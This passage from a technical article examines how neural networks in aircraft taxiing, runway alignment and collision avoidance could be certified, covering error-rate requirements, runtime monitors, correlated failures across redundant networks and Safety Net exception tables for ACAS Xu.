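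The edge lanes also have the fewest images, about 9% of the total. TaxiNet never estimated that an aircraft in the far left lane was right of the line, and the model sets the probability of that mistake to zero. By the 3/n rule, however, 398 images without such a mistake are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but the computation was too slow for all but the shortest runs.

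The width of the lanes also affects which estimates count as errors. An estimate of 1.7 metres for a true distance of 1.5 metres counts as a wrong lane, while an error of 3 metres across the centre line can count as correct. The chain's time steps are also coarse, because an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with its nose 23 degrees off the line needs about 1.6 seconds to cross one lane. The simulated aircraft in *GUARDIAN* (2026), a study of a safety filter for systems under adversarial attack, moves at that speed and updates its steering ten times a second. Such a controller would use 16 images in the time that the Markov chain allows for one. The chain exaggerates the risk if the errors in those images are scattered, because they mostly cancel out, but it is closer to the truth if all 16 images share the same error.

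For this reason, Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt", and the same applies to the 0.91% and 0.40% above. These figures are more useful for comparing designs with each other than with a safety objective.

Later work treats position and heading as continuous instead of using lanes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) analyses a smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, together with a learned model of the images the camera would deliver. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins an image generator and a taxiing controller into a single network with only four inputs, which is small enough for verification software to handle. Proofs about such a system hold for the generated images, so the generator limits what they cover, just as test data limits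 what testing covers. For example, a proof does not cover low sun if the generator never produces it.

Other researchers instead change the decision-making by adding a shield, which blocks commands that could lead to a failure, given how wrong the estimate might be. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reproduces the taxiing task with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves.

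### Writing the requirement

An assessor can also run the calculation backwards, from an acceptable risk to a requirement on the network. This needs a precise statement of the risk. Agogino and colleagues observe that the usual performance metrics for models do not readily relate to safety objectives. They give an example of a requirement on the whole aircraft: with a probability of at most 0.001, it shall "eventually" be more than 8 metres from the centre line. In the notation of probabilistic temporal logic, this is

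P≤0.001 [ F |cte| > 8 ]

where cte (cross-track error) is the distance from the line and F means "at some point in the future".

The formula has no time limit. Every state in the TaxiNet chain carries some risk, so an aircraft that taxied forever would eventually leave the taxiway or turn too far. A workable requirement needs a fixed period, such as one taxi run. With the simple model above and a run of 20 steps, limiting the probability of either failure to 0.001 allows the network an error rate of about 1% per step.

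If a regulator classed leaving the taxiway as major, the limit would be 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. With four-hour flights and two taxi runs per flight, each run could fail with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the network could err in about 0.15% of steps. The limit per run would be 50 times stricter than the original 0.001, but the limit on the network's error rate would be only 7 times stricter. This holds only if the errors are independent. If 90% of errors repeat, even the original limit of 0.001 allows an error rate of only about 0.006%.

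It is easy to make mistakes when writing a requirement formally, as in Agogino and colleagues' companion requirement on heading. The English version requires a low probability that the aircraft turns by more than 35 degrees. But the formal version limits the probability that the heading is *within* 35 degrees to 0.002, so any aircraft that starts out pointing along the taxiway violates it at once.

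Engineers can write requirements in restricted English instead of writing logic by hand. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends NASA's requirements tool FRET, which translates such sentences into logic that PRISM can check. Each sentence has fields for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the probability, the timing and the required response. For example, one requirement for a taxi, take-off and landing system by the aerospace company RTX is that, in automatic take-off mode, the system must detect any runway intrusion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99.

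The meaning of the sentence depends on where the probability is placed. Suppose intrusions occur in one take-off out of a thousand and the detector never works. If the 0.99 applied to the whole sentence, the system would still pass, because in 99.9% of take-offs there is nothing to detect. Mavridou and colleagues therefore apply the probability only to the response, so it counts only when an intrusion has occurred.

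The researchers checked the translation by generating small random Markov chains and comparing PRISM's result for each formula with an independently calculated answer. This exposed a mistake in their rules that they consider easy to miss by eye. The tool could express 334 of the 391 requirements they collected, including all 21 from RTX, but agreeing that those 21 formulas meant what RTX intended still took about 30 hours of discussion. A translator also cannot check whether the engineer chose the right condition or number, so it might well have accepted the reversed heading requirement.

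### Which wrong estimates are tolerable

A single error rate is a crude requirement for a network whose mistakes matter more in some places than in others. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network out of the analysis, allows any estimate at any time, and finds the estimates that would make the controller cause a failure. With three lanes and three headings, there are nine possible estimates. The model gives the following numbers of safe estimates.

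| True state | Estimates that do not lead directly to a failure |
|---|---|
| Centre lane, pointing straight | 9 of 9 |
| Centre lane, pointing left or right | 6 of 9 |
| Side lane, pointing straight | 6 of 9 |
| Side lane, pointing outwards | 3 of 9 |

No single mistake is dangerous when the aircraft is in the centre lane and pointing straight. Once it has turned to either side, three of the nine estimates lead directly to a failure, even in the centre lane. In a side lane with the nose pointing outwards, the network has to give one of the three estimates that make the controller turn back. Only one of the three is correct, but the other two are harmless. Developers can test the network against such rules one image at a time, without a video sequence, and the project's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

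In the study's measurements, TaxiNet correctly estimates both lane and heading in 31% of images when the aircraft is in the left lane pointing left, and also in 31% when it is in the right lane pointing right. But 97% of its estimates are safe on the left, compared with only 74% on the right. An accuracy requirement would treat the two situations alike, although a dangerous estimate is about nine times as likely on the right.

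## Runway alignment after landing with three neural networks

An aircraft that has just touched down is moving too fast to stop immediately if its steering goes wrong, and people may die if it leaves the runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova (2026), examines a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep the aircraft on the centre line at this stage. The FAA sponsored the study and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

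Paul and colleagues assumed that the system needs assurance level A, the strictest, because they wanted a hard test for their method of arguing that a network is safe. In an earlier phase of the project, they had applied the method to a level D function, whose failure would have been minor. The new system could land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005, or assist pilots who can still fly. Only one of its two versions has a human who can override the autopilot.

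### From three cameras to the autopilot

The aircraft has one camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each camera supplies its own perception unit, with an input filter and a neural network. The filter discards images unlike the training data. Like TaxiNet, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, receives all three pairs of estimates, decides on a correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

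Nobody has built this system. Paul and colleagues used an existing network that other researchers had trained on public images from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna 208B moves along a single runway. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, shrinks the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels and divides it into 128 squares. It then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each square. These 128 averages, shifted so that their mean is 0.5, are the network's only input.

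The table gives the test loss of this network and of four others trained in only one kind of light. The loss is the average squared error, with the errors in distance and angle added together.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
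| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |

The network trained on all conditions is the obvious choice because the daytime networks are useless at night, but its loss at night is still four to six times its loss during the day. All the test images show the runway it was trained on, so the table doesn't indicate how well it would perform at another airport.

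An assessor cannot convert such a loss into a failure probability. A loss of 3.7 could mean that the estimated position is 1.9 metres off for every image, which is harmless on a wide runway. It could also mean that the estimate is 61 metres off for one image in 1,000 and exact for the rest. Paul and colleagues list quantifying a model's failure probability, as engineers do for sensors, among the problems still to solve.

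### Failure conditions at three levels

The hazard assessment covers the landing phase and considers loss and malfunction separately at each level of the system.

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| The three perception units together | Loss of correction data from all three | Hazardously misleading correction data |
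| One network | Out-of-distribution input, for example after a change to the camera: the filter rejects the image and the network gives no estimate | Robustness failure: the network misreads an image with ordinary noise or distortion that was missing from its training data |

Paul and colleagues rate all six as catastrophic and present them as examples, since a full assessment would find more. Correction data are hazardously misleading when they are wrong and the flight management system steers by them anyway. The study sets no threshold, in metres or degrees, for how wrong the data must be.

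By the FAA's definition, the two entries in the bottom row are failure modes of a part, not failure conditions. Their catastrophic rating is also odd, because the aircraft may well stay on the runway if one network misreads an image and the other two are right. The rating makes sense only if the assessor gives no credit for the other two networks.

The table leaves out the most ordinary kind of mistake. The camera is working, the weather is normal and the image resembles the training images, but the network has never seen this particular view and estimates the aircraft's position 10 metres too far left. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for a model and not necessarily a failure, yet they class it as a failure condition of the component. Their definition covers any behaviour that can contribute to a violation of the larger system's safety assessment, whether or not anything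 has broken. The autopilot would steer just as wrongly if the same estimate came from a damaged camera.

This definition closes the gap in the FAA's wording, which a strict reader could take to exclude ML mistakes from the assessment. It also affects the design, because the perception unit cannot catch the mistake. The filter correctly passes the image, which is normal, and the network's estimate can be checked only against what the network learned in training. Developers cannot exclude the mistake by writing a stricter requirement for the network either, because the possible views are unlimited and some will always be new. The safeguard therefore has to be downstream, in equipment that receives the estimate and can check it against other information, which is why the design has three units.

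### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues build their safety argument on the Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative that began in 2016. According to Delseny and colleagues, the aim was to find a minimum set of properties such that a product that has all of them can be certified. There are three:

- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what its users want.
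- Correctness: the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Applicants can choose how to show this. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) explain in *ML meets aerospace* that the FAA wants to learn from applicants' proposed methods before it writes detailed standards. For each property, the applicant makes a claim and supports it with premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

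For a neural network, the training data partly replace a written design, so the argument for intent covers the data as well as the requirements. The data must match the operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples. To show correctness, engineers test the network on data that the developers have not used, once after training and again on the aircraft's hardware.

Innocuity is the hardest to show. In conventional software, an engineer can find a routine that no requirement calls for and either remove it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can divide a neural network into required and superfluous parts in this way. Paul and colleagues instead ask for a list of all the component's failure conditions and a requirement that mitigates each one, either on the component or on downstream equipment. They derive these example requirements.

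| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception unit | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line during approach and landing |
| Network | Compute this angle when it receives an image that the filter has passed |
| Training data | Include artificial variations of the images that cover every known natural variation able to affect the output |
| Flight management system | Announce a failure when the corrections from all three units disagree for 10 cycles in a row |

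The first two mention the angle but not the distance from the centre line, which the flight management system also needs. They also give no tolerance. Estimates are never exact, so a strict reader would reject every network, while a lenient one could accept any. An applicant who submitted them would have trouble showing intent, which requires a complete description.

The requirement on training data is meant to prevent robustness failures, but it specifies what developers must do rather than how well the network must perform. A developer could add rain, blur and tilted images to the training set, as required, and still end up with a network that does badly in rain. The requirement also covers only known variations, and the worst surprises tend to come from features nobody thought of, such as the snow behind the bears.

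The argument for innocuity has a similar weakness. It shows that every listed failure condition has a mitigation, but Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a real-world system. They also collected no evidence for the premises, so the study demonstrates the form of the argument but does not show that this network has the three properties. Delseny and colleagues had already judged the properties too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement. The properties are still useful for finding weak points. Luettig and colleagues applied them to a learned system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft's computers and found several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the safety argument.

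### What an input filter costs

A filter that rejects an image turns a possible malfunction into a loss of function. This was an improvement for the traffic detector, because pilots who know that the system is down can look out of the window. For runway alignment, Paul and colleagues rate both outcomes as catastrophic, because a fast-moving aircraft needs steering immediately. Rejecting an image still helps when only one unit is affected, since the flight management system can ignore a missing estimate more easily than a wrong one. It doesn't help when all three filters reject their images at once.

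Filters can also have serious drawbacks, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) found for a network that locates runways in simulated landing images. By the paper's strict criterion, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues added three monitors in series. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second compares simple image statistics, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produces when it is right. The percentages below are derived from the paper's results.

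| Monitor | Images rejected | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the wrong outputs. On these images, the first two monitors therefore do hardly better than chance, and only the check inside the network does clearly better. Together, the three monitors reject correct outputs on 31% of all images, and the accepted outputs are only slightly more reliable than without monitoring. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical systems.

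The image-statistics monitor works much better on images that are actually unusual. In the heaviest simulated fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the monitor caught nearly all of these. But it rejected 95% of the images in total, so about two-thirds of all the images were rejected even though the network was right on them. Three cameras on one aircraft are in the same fog, so with monitors like this one, all three units would probably stop giving estimates together, which is a catastrophic failure condition in the GE assessment. An applicant who wants approval to land in fog could not rely on fog being rare.

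A filter may also pass the images that the network handles worst. The GE network was trained on night images, so a filter that rejects unfamiliar images should let them through, although the network's loss is several times higher at night than by day. The camera also sets the average pixel value of every image to 0.5 before the filter receives it, so the filter cannot measure how dark the scene was.

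When the rejection happens makes a large difference. If the filters reject images during the approach, the crew or the autopilot can still break off the landing. The example requirements already have the units running by then, so a designer could allow a touchdown only if all three give estimates that agree. This would turn many catastrophic losses into missed approaches. It would not help with spray, a patch of fog on the runway or a camera that fails on touchdown.

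### The disagreement alarm

The flight management system has to catch the mistakes that the filters let through. Paul and colleagues do not specify how it combines the three estimates, and they describe redundancy as one simple example among several possible safeguards. Suppose the system follows any two units that agree.

| Wrong units | What the flight management system receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
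| One | Two estimates that agree and one that differs | Correct steering, no alarm |
| Two, in different ways | Three different estimates | Alarm after 10 cycles, steering data lost |
| Two, in the same way | Two wrong estimates that agree and a correct one that differs | Wrong steering, no alarm |
| Three, in the same way | Three estimates that agree | Wrong steering, no alarm |

Two wrong units are therefore enough to cause a failure condition. If they disagree, the alarm turns the malfunction into a loss, as the filter does. A supervising pilot can then take over, but in the version without one, the aircraft has no steering data left.

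The delay of 10 cycles could also be too long. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second with its nose 2 degrees off the centre line drifts sideways by about 2 metres per second. If the system processes ten images per second, the alarm comes after one second, when the aircraft has drifted about 2 metres. At one image per second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images, the alarm comes after 10 seconds, when the aircraft has drifted about 21 metres and is almost at the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

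Engineers would also have to define how far apart two estimates must be to "disagree", because they are almost never identical. If the night-time loss of 15.7 came entirely from position errors, a typical error would be 4 metres, and two units with independent errors would typically differ by 5.6 metres. Healthy units would then often disagree under a tolerance of 2 metres, and under a tolerance of 10 metres a unit that is 9 metres off would still agree with a correct one.

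### The arithmetic of shared causes

If each unit gives a hazardously wrong estimate in one landing out of 1,000 and the errors are independent, all three are wrong in one landing out of a billion, or 10⁻⁹. This appears to be exactly what the rules require for a catastrophic condition.

The result is very different if some errors have a shared cause, such as a low sun, a wet runway or a gap in all three networks' training data. If 1% of each network's errors have a shared cause, all three networks are wrong in 10⁻³ × 1%, or 10⁻⁵, of landings. Reliability engineers call the fraction of errors with a shared cause the beta factor.

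| Assumption | Failures per landing if each unit errs once in 1,000 | Unit error rate needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, and the system fails only if all three units are wrong | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent errors, and two wrong units are enough | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 55,000 |
| 1% of errors affect all three units | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 million |

The middle row shows that even fully independent units are not enough here, because two wrong units can cause the failure. If the units' errors have shared causes, the designers gain little more than a factor of 100 from the extra units, and each unit has to be almost as reliable as the whole system.

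The errors do not need to have one identifiable cause. If each unit errs once in 10,000 landings by day and once in 100 at night, and one landing in eleven is at night, its average error rate is still one in 1,000. If the errors are otherwise independent, all three units are wrong in about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of landings, which is about 90 times the 10⁻⁹ obtained by multiplying the averages.

An applicant could not establish by testing how often the units share errors. By the 3/n rule, showing that at most 1% of errors are shared takes 300 observed errors, none of them shared. If each of the three units errs once in 1,000 landings, collecting 300 errors takes about 100,000 landings. Reducing the rate of shared errors to 10⁻⁹ per landing without improving the units would require that only one error in a million be shared, and showing this would take a billion landings.

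The FAA's rule on single failures also covers failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent, so it may decide the case before anyone calculates a probability. An applicant whose three networks were trained on the same images would therefore have to explain why they do not make the same mistakes.

### How often separately trained networks err together

The GE study has no data on this because its images come from a single camera on the right wing. Experiments with other software give little support for assuming independence. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron,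 Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failures.

Learned models can also make correlated errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained different kinds of models on the same data and compared their errors. On a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of models. On house prices, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated. The models were deliberately quick to train and not very accurate, so the results are better evidence of the pattern than of how large the effect would be in a carefully built system.

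The closest comparison with the three-camera design comes from a driving simulator. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) counted the errors that all the detectors made, which no voting rule can correct. They included both missed objects and false detections.

| Detectors | Objects that all of them get wrong |
|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 19% |
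| One network, three cameras | 13% |
| Three networks of similar design, one camera | 13% |
| Three networks of different designs, one camera | 5% to 10% |
| Five networks of different designs, one camera | 4% |

If three detectors were each wrong on 19% of objects independently, all three would be wrong on 0.7%. The measured figures are roughly 8 to 19 times as high. About two-thirds of the single detector's errors remain with three cameras and one network, and between about a quarter and a half remain with three different networks. Both fractions are far above the 1% in the calculation above.

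These results do not carry over directly to an aircraft. The detectors in the simulator are wrong much more often than any landing system could be, and nobody knows whether rare errors overlap as much as common ones. The cameras were also only 30 centimetres apart, whereas cameras on the nose and wings would have more distinct views. Nagao and Machida also expected the side cameras to detect every object the centre camera could see, even objects hidden from the side, which makes extra cameras look less useful than they are.

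They propose combining different architectures. Three versions of the same popular family of detectors shared more than twice as many errors as the best mixed trio. For the GE design, this suggests using a different kind of network for each camera instead of three copies of one. That would probably reduce the shared errors by only a small factor, but the design needs a reduction by a factor of many thousands. Different networks can also fail from the same external cause, such as glare that hides the centre line from every camera.

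### Checks with other information

Engineers can check a network's output against facts that do not come from a network, instead of comparing networks with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) does this with the known shape of the runway.

1. The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
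2. Software calculates the aircraft position that fits the four marks best.
3. From that position, it calculates where the real corners should appear in the image.
4. If the marks are further from these points than the stated uncertainty can explain, the system rejects the result.

The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect a faulty satellite signal. When Valentin and colleagues simulated a network that put the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place, the check clearly separated the wrong results from the normal ones. The check becomes weaker as the errors in the corners become more correlated, and it fails if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if a network marked a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners would be consistent with each other and the check would miss the error. The check would also need other reference points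 after touchdown, because the near corners are then behind the aircraft.

Another option is to look inside the network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that a model can be unable to handle an input even when the input lies within the operational design domain and several models agree on it. They decomposed the internal values of a landing network into 512 recurring patterns, some of which correspond to runway edges and markings. A simple classifier that checks for 34 of these patterns estimates whether the network has found enough of a runway to be trusted. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time.

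Such a check could catch cases where all three networks agree on a position but none has found the runway. The test was fairly easy, however, because the bad images were crops that contained none of the runway's corners. It does not show how the classifier would perform when a network recognises the runway's markings but mistakes an edge line for the centre line, which is a more plausible error for an aircraft already on the runway.

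A position from a different kind of sensor would help with that error too. Paul and colleagues expect the flight management system to combine the networks' estimates with other sensor data, but they do not include this in their requirements. Suppose a radio signal along the centre line is wrong in one landing out of 10,000, for reasons unrelated to light or training data. If all three cameras are wrong together in 10⁻⁵ of landings, the cameras and the radio are both wrong in 10⁻⁹ of landings. But when they disagree, the flight management system cannot tell which is wrong. To keep steering, it needs a third source that is just as different from the other two, or a pilot. Airliners already follow such a radio signal along the runway in automatic landings, so the cameras would be most useful at airports without one. There, designers would have to use satellite navigation for the comparison.

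## Collision avoidance tables compressed into a neural network

Engineers can find all of a network's mistakes before the aircraft flies if the network has a limited number of possible inputs and they know the right answer to each. This is possible for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems meant to replace TCAS. ACAS Xa issues advisories to the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also issue advisories to turn.

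The developers of ACAS X work out its advice in advance. They assign probabilities to the ways two aircraft might move, and a program uses these to score every possible advisory in each situation on a grid. Advisories score higher when they reduce the risk of collision and avoid needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and issues the advisory with the best score.

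The ACAS Xu table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five advisories, "clear of conflict" means no action is needed, and the other four are for a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

### A table too large for the aircraft

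*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full calculation for ACAS Xu produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Even with a grid 180 times coarser, the table had 120 million points with five scores each and took up more than 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores and stored only its parameters, which took up 2.4 MB.

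A small error in a score can make the second-best advisory look like the best. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a larger penalty for errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this penalty, the network matched the table in 90% to 94% of the situations that call for a turn, compared with 72% to 74% without it.

Most situations in the table need no action, so a network can agree with the table nearly everywhere and still often disagree with it where action is needed. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the most widely studied ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the situations that need no action, but in only 57% to 70% of those that need a turn.

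### Storing the exceptions

A Safety Net combines a neural network with an exact table of the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) build one in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

1. They train the network on the whole table. They hold back no test data, because there are no other inputs and the network is supposed to memorise the table.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
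3. Wherever the two differ, they store the entry and its correct advisory in a small table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the small table. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

If the full table has 10 million entries and the network gets 0.5% of them wrong, the small table of corrections has 50,000 entries. A worse network would need a larger table of corrections, but the advice would be just as accurate.

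Once the exceptions are stored, no input on the grid gets a wrong answer, so the failure probability in Pai's sense is zero there, whatever the mix of inputs.

Christensen and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 design for ACAS Xu by Mathieu Damour and colleagues, who divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. Damour's team used formal proof tools to check whether the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the boxes where the tools could not confirm this. Their guarantee also covers the points between grid points, but only for aircraft at about the same altitude flying at fixed speeds. The networks took up at least 122 MB and the stored boxes less than 0.2 MB. In 2022, Christophe Gabreau and colleagues built a certification argument on this design. They treated the table as the specification, so a system meets its requirements if it agrees with the table everywhere.

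### The 2026 study and its memory savings

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published their study in August 2026. They used two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, both presented in Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). HCAS uses 40 small networks to order turns, and VCAS uses nine to order climbs and descents.

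Christensen and colleagues tried networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 neurons per layer and three activation functions, the formulas each neuron applies to its input. They trained some networks to reproduce all the scores and others only to name the best advisory. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Among the smaller networks, those trained only to name the best advisory typically needed less than a tenth as many stored exceptions as the others. The table shows the final systems, with sizes in millions of bytes. The last row and the numbers of entries and exceptions are calculated from the study's figures.

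| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get wrong | 0.35%, about 7,500 | 2.23%, about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.4 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.6 MB | 232 MB |
| Total | 5.0 MB | 234 MB |
| Plain list of the correct advisories, one byte each | 2.2 MB | 36.5 MB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4.3 GB that they say a table-based ACAS X needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the 4.3 GB is for the real ACAS Xu table, which covers many more situations than HCAS or VCAS. The last row gives a fairer comparison, because the Safety Nets return only an advisory, without scores. A plain list of the advisories would take less than half as much memory as the Safety Nets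 for HCAS and less than a sixth as much for VCAS.

A plain list of advisories is smaller than the VCAS system because each entry's position identifies its situation, so the list doesn't need to store coordinates. Each VCAS exception takes up about 280 bytes because the system has to store the situation with the advisory and be able to search for it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 21 MB, but a plain list with two advisories packed into each byte would take up only 18 MB.

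A network could save memory on a larger table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each of the 40 parts into which HCAS is divided. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each part would have about 4 million exceptions, which would take about 90 MB in the compact format. All the parts together would need about 3.5 GB, compared with 48 GB for a plain list. Even 3.5 GB is far too large for the flight management computer they cite, which has 512 MB. They warn that their sizes are not estimates for a certified system.

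Engineers can also compress the tables without a network. Boniol and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which reach the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge branches that lead to the same results. This shrinks each of the five ACAS Xu tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and matches the table at every grid point. An applicant who can use a decision diagram has no learned model to certify, so a Safety Net is hard to justify for this task.

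### Inputs and errors that the list does not cover

Christensen and colleagues list 11 EASA objectives for learned models that a Safety Net fully or partly meets, and they consider three especially important. One requires a bound on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on known ones. Here the difference is zero because the grid has no new inputs. The other two require verifying the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft against the requirements. Comparing the model's output with every table entry is more thorough than testing a sample.

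This argument is sound for the step from the table to the network. If the developers carry it out correctly, the fault tree does not need an event for ML mistakes at the grid points. But aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The directions in HCAS are 9 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one can misplace an intruder 40,000 feet away by about 3,100 feet to the side. Christensen and colleagues describe this rounding as a departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate between points. But Julian and colleagues write that the horizontal table also uses the nearest point. If so, the Safety Net's rounding error comes from the table. The rounding also removes an advantage of the network, whose scores change smoothly between points. This is partly why the network did better than the table in most of Julian and colleagues' simulations.

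Leaving out the scores also removes information that ACAS Xu uses to choose an advisory. Sensors do not give the intruder's exact position, so ACAS Xu considers several possible positions and weighs the scores for each. It also combines the scores for several intruders. A system that stores only the best advisory might find "turn left" for one intruder and "turn right" for another, with no way to choose between them. Christensen and colleagues' argument that dropping the scores does not change the advice at the grid points holds only for a single intruder whose position is known. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot handle several intruders for the same reason.

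The tables themselves may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables against ten rules that other researchers had written for the networks. One rule requires the system to order a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That rule holds in all five tables, but four of the ten fail in at least one. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the rules are at fault. If the tables are wrong, a Safety Net will reproduce their errors exactly. In the safety assessment, these would be errors in requirements, which engineers have to find through development assurance.

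The network can again make mistakes when it runs on the aircraft's processor. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* warns that borderline results can change with how a computer runs a network. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, the aircraft's processor might choose a different one from the workstation, and the list of exceptions would not include this mistake. Developers therefore have to repeat the full comparison with the final code on the aircraft's hardware. At the 46 microseconds per advisory that Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, checking all of VCAS would take 28 minutes. A processor a hundred times slower would need about two days.

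Random hardware failures can also cause wrong advisories. A memory fault in a plain table changes one advisory, but a fault in a network parameter can change the advice in many situations. The system therefore needs a way to detect corrupted memory, and the fault tree needs an event for undetected corruption.

### From a wrong advisory to a near mid-air collision

The failure condition that matters most is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Many wrong advisories do not lead to one. If the network orders a weak left turn instead of a strong one when the intruder is 40 seconds away, the system can order the strong turn a second later. But if the network orders a turn towards the intruder in the last few seconds, there may be no time to correct it. As with TaxiNet, the network's error rate therefore does not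 give the probability of the failure condition.

Engineers estimate the risk of a near mid-air collision by simulating encounters with varied flight paths and sensor noise, then comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) cites a probability of about 10⁻⁴ per encounter, from 1.5 million simulated encounters with the networks. If an aircraft had one such encounter in 1,000 flight hours, the probability would be 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. On a large aeroplane, this would just meet the FAA's objective for a hazardous condition but not the one for a catastrophic condition.

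A system can lower the average risk of collision and still cause some collisions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and five with it. The system has cut the risk by 95%, but one of the five might be an encounter that would have ended safely without it. Bak and Tran found a case like this, in which the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the network commanded a turn back toward that path.

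An assessor should count advisories that turn the aircraft into the intruder's path separately, because they create a new danger, whereas a wrong "clear of conflict" only removes a protection. A pilot who sees the intruder may refuse the turn, but an autopilot that follows advisories automatically will make it.

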